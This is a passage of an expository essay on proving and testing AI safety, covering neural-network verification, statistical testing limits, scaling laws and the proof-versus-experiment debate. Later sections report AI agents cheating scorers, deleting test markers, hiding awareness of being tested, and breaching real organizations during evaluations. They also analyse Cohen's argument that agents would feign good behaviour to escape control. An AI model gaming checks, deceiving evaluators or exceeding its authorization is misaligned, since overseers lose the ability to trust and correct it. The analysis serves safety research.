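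Branching tightens the bounds by dividing the region. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the result is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the same bounds hold for the other half. With 100 equal pieces, the bounds are −0.01 and 0.01. But dividing each of ten inputs into 100 parts gives 10²⁰ pieces, so branching alone becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

Better methods keep track of how results depend on the inputs. For x − x, the dependence cancels and the bound is exactly 0. In a network, this is harder because of units such as the ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Its output is the size of x without the sign, so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, because each unit by itself can reach 1. There are two ways to do better:

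- The verifier can branch on the sign of x. If x is positive, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x is negative, it is the other way round. The output is at most 1 in both cases.
- It can bound each unit by a straight line. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The sum of these is exactly 1.

Most leading verifiers combine bounds of this general kind with branching. Once the verifier has fixed each unit as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. Units whose inputs can't change sign within the region need no branching, so the number of uncertain units often matters more than the network's total size. With 30 uncertain units there may be about a billion cases, and with 100 about 10³⁰.

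Good verifiers can skip most of these cases, but probably not always, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input represents a switch, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes the penalty ReLU(c − a − b), which is positive if c is on while a and b are off. Another penalty, a − ReLU(2a − 1), is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of these penalties over all conditions and switches, which is positive for every input if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore be used to solve all these puzzles quickly. No known algorithm does that, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

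### What the verification competition covers

Developers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems. A verifier gets 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers often don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply its counterexample, and the organizers run the network on that input. A false proof may therefore go unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample.

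The problems range from the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions and each have five inputs and 300 hidden units, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A network's size alone doesn't show how hard it is to verify, because a verifier may succeed on a huge network if the input region is small enough to leave few units uncertain. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which won in 2025, can also handle transformers, the type of network behind language models.

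Hatfield-Dodds objects that proofs wrongly treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. This is less of a problem here than it may seem, because PyRAT, which came third, is designed to give bounds that stay valid despite rounding. His objection about the size of language models is harder to answer.

Verification is also limited by the properties it can prove. A robustness proof for one photograph shows that small changes to it don't alter the answer, but not that the answer is correct or that the same holds for other photographs. For a language model, people would like to prove something like "no prompt leads to instructions for making a weapon". But prompts with the same meaning don't form a simple region of numbers, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, and faster verifiers wouldn't solve either problem.

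### Learned controllers with Lyapunov functions

Controllers have clearer goals. Suppose a machine's distance x from its target grows by half at each step unless a motor corrects it, and the motor can push by at most 1:

new x = 1.5x + u

A small network might learn to set u = −x when x is between −1 and 1, and to push as hard as possible against the error otherwise. ReLUs can represent this rule exactly, as u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

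A verifier can prove that the controller works by using the size of x as a Lyapunov function and checking that it falls at every step. Between −1 and 1, each step halves x. Above 1, the rule is x → 1.5x − 1, the runaway rule from the first section, which reduces x only if x is below 2. The controller therefore brings the machine to its target from any starting point between −2 and 2, and fails outside that range. Hundreds of tests between −1 and 1 would not reveal this limit.

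For realistic machines, people don't know a suitable Lyapunov function, so they train a second network to act as one. The verifier looks for a state in the chosen region where the function fails to decrease. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data, train again and repeat the search. The proof is about the final networks, so the training itself needs no guarantee. They also have to show that the machine never leaves the region. They usually treat a small area around the target separately, because the decrease shrinks towards zero there and even slightly loose bounds would make the proof fail. In the example, the decrease at x = 0.01 is only 0.005.

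According to Kaulen and colleagues, a new method in α,β-CROWN can more than halve the problem size and running time for such Lyapunov functions. These proofs come closer than most to showing that a learned system does what people want, because reaching a target is often the goal. But they depend heavily on the model of the machine. If the error really grows by a factor of 1.6, the controller works only for starting errors below about 1.67. An error that starts at 1.9 rises to 2.04 and keeps growing, even though the proof covered 1.9.

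### Compact proofs

Researchers have also studied whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

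Knowing how the network works can shorten the proof. If the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can compare the attention that each pair of possible numbers receives, which takes only 4,096 comparisons, and then check the copying for each of the 64 numbers. The proof also has to bound the effect of everything else the network does.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was that trained networks contain many small errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof has no room to work out how these errors combine, so its bound has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. In a large model, this worst-case total could easily exceed the signal.

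In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings and therefore 14,400 pairs. For slightly under half of the networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time that trying every pair would take. This is a useful test of an explanation, but a language model would require a far larger saving than two-thirds, since nobody could run it on every possible prompt.

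### Rice's theorem

These difficulties concern the resources that verification requires. Rice's theorem, the basis of the objection Schmidhuber considered, holds even with unlimited time. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever sends a forbidden command. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q with all sending blocked and then sends the forbidden command. The new program sends the command if and only if Q stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

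As with self-modifications, a proof about a particular program can still be simple. For example, a program that prints 0 and stops never sends the forbidden command. A checker can also be right whenever it gives an answer, if it can sometimes say "don't know". People who need safe programs can then use only the ones it approves.

Developers can also design programs to be easy to check. CryptOpt, for example, searches for faster versions of cryptographic code by making random changes, measuring the speed and keeping the fastest version. A verified checker then has to prove that this version computes the same function as the original. No procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case, but the developers designed the search and the checker together, so the checker should be able to approve every correct version the search produces.

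### Does undecidability rule out certifying AGI?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computable procedure can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task occurs, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. An agent qualifies if its performance meets certain conditions, such as succeeding often enough. Majumdar argues that the theorem applies because this depends only on the agent's behaviour, and some agents qualify while others don't.

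Even if this is correct, it rules out only a certifier that always gives an answer and is never wrong. Majumdar goes further and calls self-improvement "ill-posed" if it relies on an agent certifying itself or its successors. But to certify a successor, an agent needs a proof only about that successor. Like a Gödel machine, it can reject candidates that have no proof. It would reject some good ones this way, but that doesn't make certification impossible.

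Schmidhuber's reply about infinite domains also points to a problem with the theorem, because Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the budget sets a fixed limit on running time, an agent can read and write only a limited amount. It then has finitely many possible behaviours, and a finite table could list which of them count as AGI. A certifier could simulate the agent on every input the agent has time to read and look up the result. The table would be enormous, and perhaps nobody knows how to fill it in, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that such a certifier can't exist. The argument would need a budget that grows with the task, and a separate proof for that case.

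Majumdar also argues that no sound formal theory can prove "this agent is an AGI" for exactly the agents that are AGIs, because one could then decide whether any given agent is an AGI by searching for proofs. That search succeeds if the agent is an AGI but may go on forever if it isn't, because the assumption doesn't provide a proof that the agent is *not* an AGI. The same argument would show that no sound theory can prove "this program stops" for exactly the programs that stop, yet ordinary arithmetic does this, since a record of the program's steps can serve as the proof.

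Majumdar argues more convincingly that a claim about general intelligence has to name the tasks and resources it refers to. But that is a requirement for a specification, and it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that an agent meets the specification.

### Proofs written by AI

Most of the labour in projects like seL4 went into the proofs, so AI that writes proofs could make verification much less work. As Tegmark and Omohundro argued, nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs.

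*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Lean usually requires more of the proof to be written out than Dafny and Verus, which leave much of it to automatic solvers. On the easier task of completing the proof of an existing Dafny program, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what they could do by late 2026.

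Most of these problems were short, so we can't directly estimate the labour of verifying a kernel from the success rate. The hard part of seL4 was finding invariants that connect distant parts of the code, and a model that can verify a thousand small functions may still fail to find them. But if AI reduced the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof to one, verifying the kernel would take less labour than writing it, and many more developers might consider verification worthwhile.

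The specification would still need human attention. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof is very short. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A person writing both the program and the proof would notice that an empty list is useless, but an AI rewarded for proofs that pass the checker might not treat it as a mistake.

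Bugs in IronFleet's tools let them approve incorrect programs, but people who used IronFleet were unlikely to exploit these bugs because they wanted correct programs. An AI that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted is more likely to find such a bug, even by accident. When proofs are easy to produce, it is therefore more important to keep the checker small and to have a second, independent checker confirm the result.

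Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, far less than the proof. It was this quick because the developers knew what a kernel should do and could describe it in 4,900 lines. An AI that writes proofs quickly would help just as much with a household robot, but only after someone had managed to describe what the robot should do.

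## What can testing establish, and where does it fail?

Testing a household robot doesn't require a formal description of a clean home. A tester can have the robot clean 100 rooms and then look at the floors. If all the floors are clean, that is evidence about the next room, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

If the robot fails in a proportion p of rooms, its chance of cleaning n rooms without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 rooms, 3/n is 3%, and a robot that failed more often than that would have had at most about a 5% chance of cleaning them all without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

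A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. That takes 35 days at one second per trial and 342 years at one hour per trial. If one trial fails, the same bound requires about 4.7 million trials in total. If the developers repair the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking they should start testing again from zero.

This calculation needs no knowledge of how the robot works, but it has three premises:

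- The trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions for a chatbot and rephrases each one 100 times. If rephrasing never changes whether the chatbot fails, the 3,000 trials are worth only 30, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.
- The conditions are the same in testing and in use. If one in 1,000 real cases is of a kind that the tests left out, and the system always fails on those, it fails in at least 0.1% of real cases however many tests it passed. Attackers make this worse because they look for the cases where the system fails.
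- The scoring is correct. If the scorer overlooks 90% of failures at random, three million apparently clean trials support a bound of only one in 100,000.

### Very high reliability

Even when all three premises hold, some requirements are too strict to test. Civil aircraft, for example, must have no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to an estimate cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

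In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement about ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would occur after 114 years on average.

Developers could instead fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini describe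 a control system whose average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose about 12-fold.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so independence would predict that a given pair fails together on one input in a million. But even if the two versions fail independently on the hard inputs, they fail together on one input in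 10,000. The same thing could happen if several AI models with similar training checked one another's work.

Littlewood and Strigini also estimate the chance that a system keeps working when the only evidence is t hours without a failure. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Anyone who is much more confident than this needs other evidence, such as the record of similar products. Such a record also gives limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, they put the chance that it succeeds the next time at 11/12, about 92%.

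These limits also affect the dispute between proof and testing. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can show whether formal verification produces better software than voting does, but only at low or moderate levels of reliability. At the highest levels, failures are too rare to count, so people have to choose a method by extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

How much testing is feasible depends on the system. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that acts ten times per second would need over a million years of testing, but one that acts once a month would need only 16 days if testers could run it every tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation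 of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit. They write that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring now matter more.

A developer can give a language model millions of prompts in a few days, so the number of trials is often a smaller problem than the three premises.

### From small models to large ones

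For a new architecture, developers usually test small models and extrapolate to large ones. A scaling law is a curve fitted to such tests. In a typical form, the loss is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, E is a minimum that no amount of computation can beat, and A and α are constants that people estimate from small models. Suppose α is 0.1, and the loss is 1.6 above the minimum at one unit of computation. It will then be 1.27 above it at 10 units, 1.01 at 100 and 0.80 at 1,000. Someone who had measured only these four models would predict 0.40 at a million units.

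The curve often continues, though no theorem guarantees that it will. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that a curve of this form, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. None of the convergence theorems in earlier sections gave a comparable prediction for a model of that size.

Predicting which architecture will be better is harder. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in the same code, using a standard model with 223 million parameters. Most of the changes didn't meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase the researchers were using. The researchers asked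 the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. So most of the original experiments were probably accurate, but they were poor evidence about other implementations and tasks.

That study didn't compare different scales. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 mostly newer changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters and repeated some of the tests at 3 billion. They trained the unmodified model three times to see how much results varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, but with 19 comparisons and a 5% error rate for each, there is about a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Self-modifying systems face the same problem when they test repeatedly. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained, Softpick and HybridNorm.

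Zhao and colleagues tried to train a model with HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters from three random starting points, and each time training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Softpick still helped, but it fell from first place at 1.2 billion parameters to sixth at 3 billion among the seven helpful changes they tested at both sizes. The change that ranked first at 3 billion had shown no clear benefit at 1.2 billion.

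The direction of the effects was more reliable than the ranking. All nine changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, with seven helping and two hurting. But even the evidence for Softpick is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues estimated the random variation from only three runs and then treated that estimate as exact. A test that compares three runs of Softpick with three of the standard model gives a p-value of 0.005, which would not be significant after the same correction for 19 comparisons.

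What the small tests measure also matters. In one case, replacing a standard step in the attention mechanism raised the loss by only 2.4% but reduced average accuracy on 12 sets of questions by 16 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the loss would have thought the change nearly harmless. A scaling law may therefore predict a large model's loss accurately without predicting what the model can do.

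Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, so some of the failed changes might have worked with different settings. A fuller version of one change that failed at 3 billion parameters reportedly helped a model with 671 billion. These are weaknesses of the test, but they also illustrate how much the results of such tests depend on details.

### A test that changed a decision

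Tests are most useful when they find something wrong. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

A few clear failures can be enough to stop a release. OpenAI reached this decision without three million trials or a formal definition of "authorized scope" that covered every case. As Dijkstra remarked, tests can show the presence of a problem, and these did. If the model had passed, the tests would have been weaker evidence, and how much weaker would have depended on the premises.

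### When scoring is the problem

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts where the model cheated.

The way cheating is scored can make a large difference. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and passes the other 30 by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than these tasks. Leaving out the cheated tasks gives 57%. Running more tasks of the same kind would make all three figures more precise but wouldn't bring them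 closer together.

Which of the three rules is right depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model's ability or its usefulness. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. But a fake result is useless to someone who wants the work done. Someone has to decide which of the two is being measured before the score can be interpreted.

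The scorer also has to detect cheating. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that deleted the markers got a perfect score because deleting them disabled the check. As AI systems become more capable, they may find more ways to get a good score without doing the task, so a scorer that is accurate for current models may not be accurate for later ones.

### When the system recognizes the test

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, diesel cars had software that detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. The measurements were correct, but they didn't apply to driving on the road. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that an AI system with a good understanding of its circumstances might do the same without being programmed to. It could follow the evaluators' preferences during tests and pursue other objectives in use.

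Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly against their instructions, so tests may understate how often models would do so outside them.

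Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers would observe misbehaviour in 9.8% of cases. If that share rose to 20.6% during training, they would observe it in 7.9%. They would still discover the problem, but they might conclude that training had reduced it by a fifth when the model's behaviour in use hadn't changed. If the model recognized 99% of tests, they would observe misbehaviour in 0.1% of cases.

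Researchers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested from its written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognizes a test but doesn't write this down. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends realistic tasks and tools, which may make a model less likely to notice that it is in a simulation. It also recommends recording an agent's reasoning and actions as well as the outcome, because the reasoning can reveal a problem even when the agent does no harm.

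Developers can also watch how a model behaves in real use, which almost by definition avoids the problem of test conditions differing from real ones. But the failures they find this way can cause real harm.

### When the test itself causes harm

Tests can also cause real harm even when they are meant to have no effect on the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

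The rule of three doesn't account for how much harm a failed trial does. For most software this hardly matters, because testers can stop at the first failure and repair the fault. If 1% of failures get past the barriers around a test, testers who stop at the first failure have at most about a 1% chance of causing harm outside. That risk may be acceptable if the harm is a stolen file, but it is much less acceptable if the harm is irreversible, as with the wrong door in the AIXI example.

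### Are some systems untestable?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that for some AI systems, tests are unlikely to uncover the most dangerous tendencies. Michael Cohen, the lead author, also co-wrote the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. The argument is about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. With details that Cohen gave in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, it goes roughly as follows:

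1. If people give an advanced agent the goal of maximizing its reward, and might at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity.
2. To find out whether the agent would do this, testers have to give it either a real opportunity or a fake one.
3. A real opportunity is unsafe, because the agent might succeed.
4. A fake opportunity is informative only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognizes the test can work out that it will be deployed only if it passes, so it will behave well whether or not it is dangerous.

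A passed test is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous agents can often recognize tests. For example, an agent is initially judged 20% likely to be dangerous, a safe agent always passes, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognizes the test. If a dangerous agent would recognize 5% of tests, a pass reduces the probability of danger from 20% to about 1.2%. If it would recognize half of them, a pass reduces the probability to about 11%, and if it would recognize all of them, the probability stays at 20%.

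More tests help only if the agent recognizes some of them and not others. With a 50% chance of recognition, ten passes in a row reduce the probability to about 0.02% if the agent's recognition of each test is independent of the others. But if the 50% means that the agent is either clever enough to recognize all the tests or not clever enough to recognize any, ten passes provide no more evidence than one.

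Testers can make the fake opportunity more convincing. Cohen accepts that this might work for a while, but he expects an agent to see through it eventually. Even hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the best current agents would not be relevant to the first agent that recognizes the tests. HybridNorm is a small example of a result that held at one scale and failed at the next. But a sudden failure isn't inevitable. If testers can measure how agents' awareness of being tested grows, as Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to, they may get some warning, provided agents don't learn to hide that awareness.

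I think a better reply is that an agent that can't distinguish tests from reality will also sometimes suspect a test when an opportunity to misbehave is real. If it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding, even a modest suspicion might be enough to make it behave well. However, this works only until the agent finds evidence of a real opportunity that testers couldn't have faked. And since the agent behaves well because it is unsure, a good record is no evidence of how it would behave if it were sure.

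One can also dispute the first step. In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind it, which come from an earlier paper. The agent has to be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it has to gather information when that is worthwhile. It also has to consider it possible that interfering with its own reward signal would bring it high reward, and it must lose little by experimenting with this. Finally, a takeover has to be possible. Cohen thinks the assumption about interfering with reward is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they wanted. He doesn't know what in human development makes the difference, so some training methods might produce agents more like people in this respect.

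He also says that harmless long-term planning agents could exist in theory, but that nobody knows how to make them. This is consistent with his argument that passing tests won't distinguish the harmless agents from the dangerous ones. Someone who believes that a particular agent is harmless therefore needs another reason, such as an understanding of its internal workings or a proof about its design.

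The argument is convincing for an agent that can escape control and is good at recognizing tests. It doesn't show that today's tests are useless, since an awareness rate of 20.6% is far from 100% and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did find a problem. Good results become less informative as agents improve, but failures remain informative even for very capable agents, because a dangerous agent that recognized the test would have avoided them.

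Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Governments would then need to identify such agents without testing whether they are dangerous, and Cohen suggests using proxies for capability. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) also warns that tests in real environments could do irreversible harm, and proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate.

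Cohen has also proposed a design that avoids the problem instead of testing for it. An agent works with one person inside a sealed room. Its lifetime is divided into episodes, and in each one it tries to maximize only that episode's reward. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Nothing the agent does to the outside world can therefore affect the episode's reward, so it has no reason to seek power there. The main drawback is that such an agent couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

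With this design, engineers can test a room and a button instead of having to predict what the agent would do. They can check thousands of times, with no agent inside, whether the door ever opens before the episode ends. The tests wouldn't cover a way out that nobody had thought of, and the evaluations that reached real organizations in 2026 are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

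## Should theory come before building?

If tests of an advanced agent can be misleading or dangerous, people could try to work out the theory before anyone builds one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on tiling agents, has long argued for something like this. Goertzel expects a usable theory to come only from experiments with early systems. Their camps were once closer. In 2008, Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), helped fund the start of Goertzel's OpenCog project.

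### Bridges and alchemy

In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. In the same way, a civil engineer can design one bridge and show, with a safety margin, that it will carry at least 30 tons, without predicting how much weight every possible structure will bear. Alchemists, by contrast, expected to turn lead into gold but couldn't say how much lead would make how much gold, or why the same reagents wouldn't turn gold into lead.

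Yudkowsky worries that AI researchers will work like the alchemists. They might combine algorithms until the result is intelligent, without understanding how the whole works, and then expect it to be friendly for equally vague reasons. He thinks the danger comes from builders who wrongly believe that their system will be friendly, and that ignorance isn't deadly as long as people recognize it. So his argument supports putting theory first only if builders tend to overestimate their understanding, which he thinks AI researchers have often done.

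### What MIRI wanted from proofs

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), by MIRI's then director Luke Muehlhauser, rejects many critics' belief that MIRI was asking for a guarantee. It uses cryptography to show why a proof doesn't provide one. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would require the ability to factor a large number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might break it by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

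Rabin's system encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. In a toy version, n is 77, with the secret factors 7 and 11. An attacker squares 9, which gives 81, and sends the user the remainder, 4. The user decrypts it by finding a number whose square leaves a remainder of 4, and may send back 2 instead of 9. The attacker subtracts 2 from 9 and gets 7, one of the secret factors. Rabin's proof that decrypting is as hard as factoring is still correct, but the attack works because the user does the decrypting for the attacker.

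Security proofs usually also ignore physical clues, such as how much power a computer uses while it decrypts. Some proofs are wrong. In 2007, researchers published a four-page security proof for a new kind of digital signature, and two years later another group showed how to break the signature. Muehlhauser therefore expects proofs, alongside testing, to raise confidence in a system, but never to 100%. He also doesn't expect to need a proof about a whole AGI. Perhaps only its top layer of control would have to be simple enough to verify.

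He says that a system proved correct "might work", while one without a proof "definitely won't work". The examples support only the first claim. Even Rabin's system depends on the unproved assumption that factoring is hard.

The best reason for proving an AGI's properties is self-modification. Small risks add up over many rewrites, but valid proofs from true axioms don't add any. Yudkowsky made this point about proofs in a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, and hoped that an AI could prove its own rewrites correct as efficiently as a human mathematician. But such proofs may be too hard to find, as with the Gödel machine.

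### When trial and error stops working

People made most technology safe without developing a theory first, by trying a design, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that humanity will probably survive if this also works for AI. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should focus on the cases where it doesn't. A sudden jump in ability might leave only one attempt, or an AI might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks several less dramatic problems are at least as likely to stop the process from working.

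Fixing problems can turn into hiding them. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they write software that fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI to produce behaviour that people rate highly, has the same effect. Suppose a system has 100 kinds of fault and reviewers can notice 80 of them. Training removes 60 of those and changes the other 20 so that reviewers no longer notice them. The system now has 40 faults instead of 100, but reviewers can't see any of them, and the number of hidden faults has doubled from 20 to 40.

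People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that passes every test, but nobody asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the AI which questions to ask helps only if people can judge its answers. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder couldn't easily tell whether a warning about a strange powder was true, and he would have to mix explosives to test the warning.

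Sometimes the harm also takes decades to show. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's brains over many years. A short laboratory test of an engine would have missed this. But doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s. So the harm came partly from ignoring a warning, and more theory might not have prevented it. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored.

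Wentworth's advice about priorities also assumes that work on the hard cases achieves enough. Suppose trial and error has a 60% chance of working for AI, and humanity's chance of survival is 95% if it works and 10% if it doesn't. Raising the 10% to 12% would improve the overall chance by 0.8 percentage points, while raising the 95% to 97% would improve it by 1.2. The hard cases have much more room for improvement, but that matters only if somebody knows how to improve them. Researchers can sometimes make a hard case easier by finding a small version of the problem on which to test ideas safely.

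### Goertzel's case for building first

In a 2010 essay on the website of the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, Goertzel replied to what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This is the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

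- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly come to disregard them.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless its design was provably friendly, the result would probably be an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

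Goertzel finds the first premise reasonably plausible but isn't convinced of it. He thinks human values are robust, since they have changed over time and already take many forms. He accepts that very fast self-improvement is possible, but expects a gradual path up to human-level AGI and considers an explosion very unlikely before then. He has no strong view of the last premise's probability, which he thinks depends on features of AGI that people will discover by experimenting.

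He therefore proposes building early systems such as artificial toddlers, research assistants and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing development, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

Goertzel also doubts that a provably safe AGI is feasible, because physicists may revise the laws that a proof assumes and nobody knows how to state "friendliness" precisely. He considered his own GOLEM design a possible path to provable safety, but it would take far too much computation to be practical. He also thinks waiting would do harm, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and other dangerous technologies will keep developing in the meantime.

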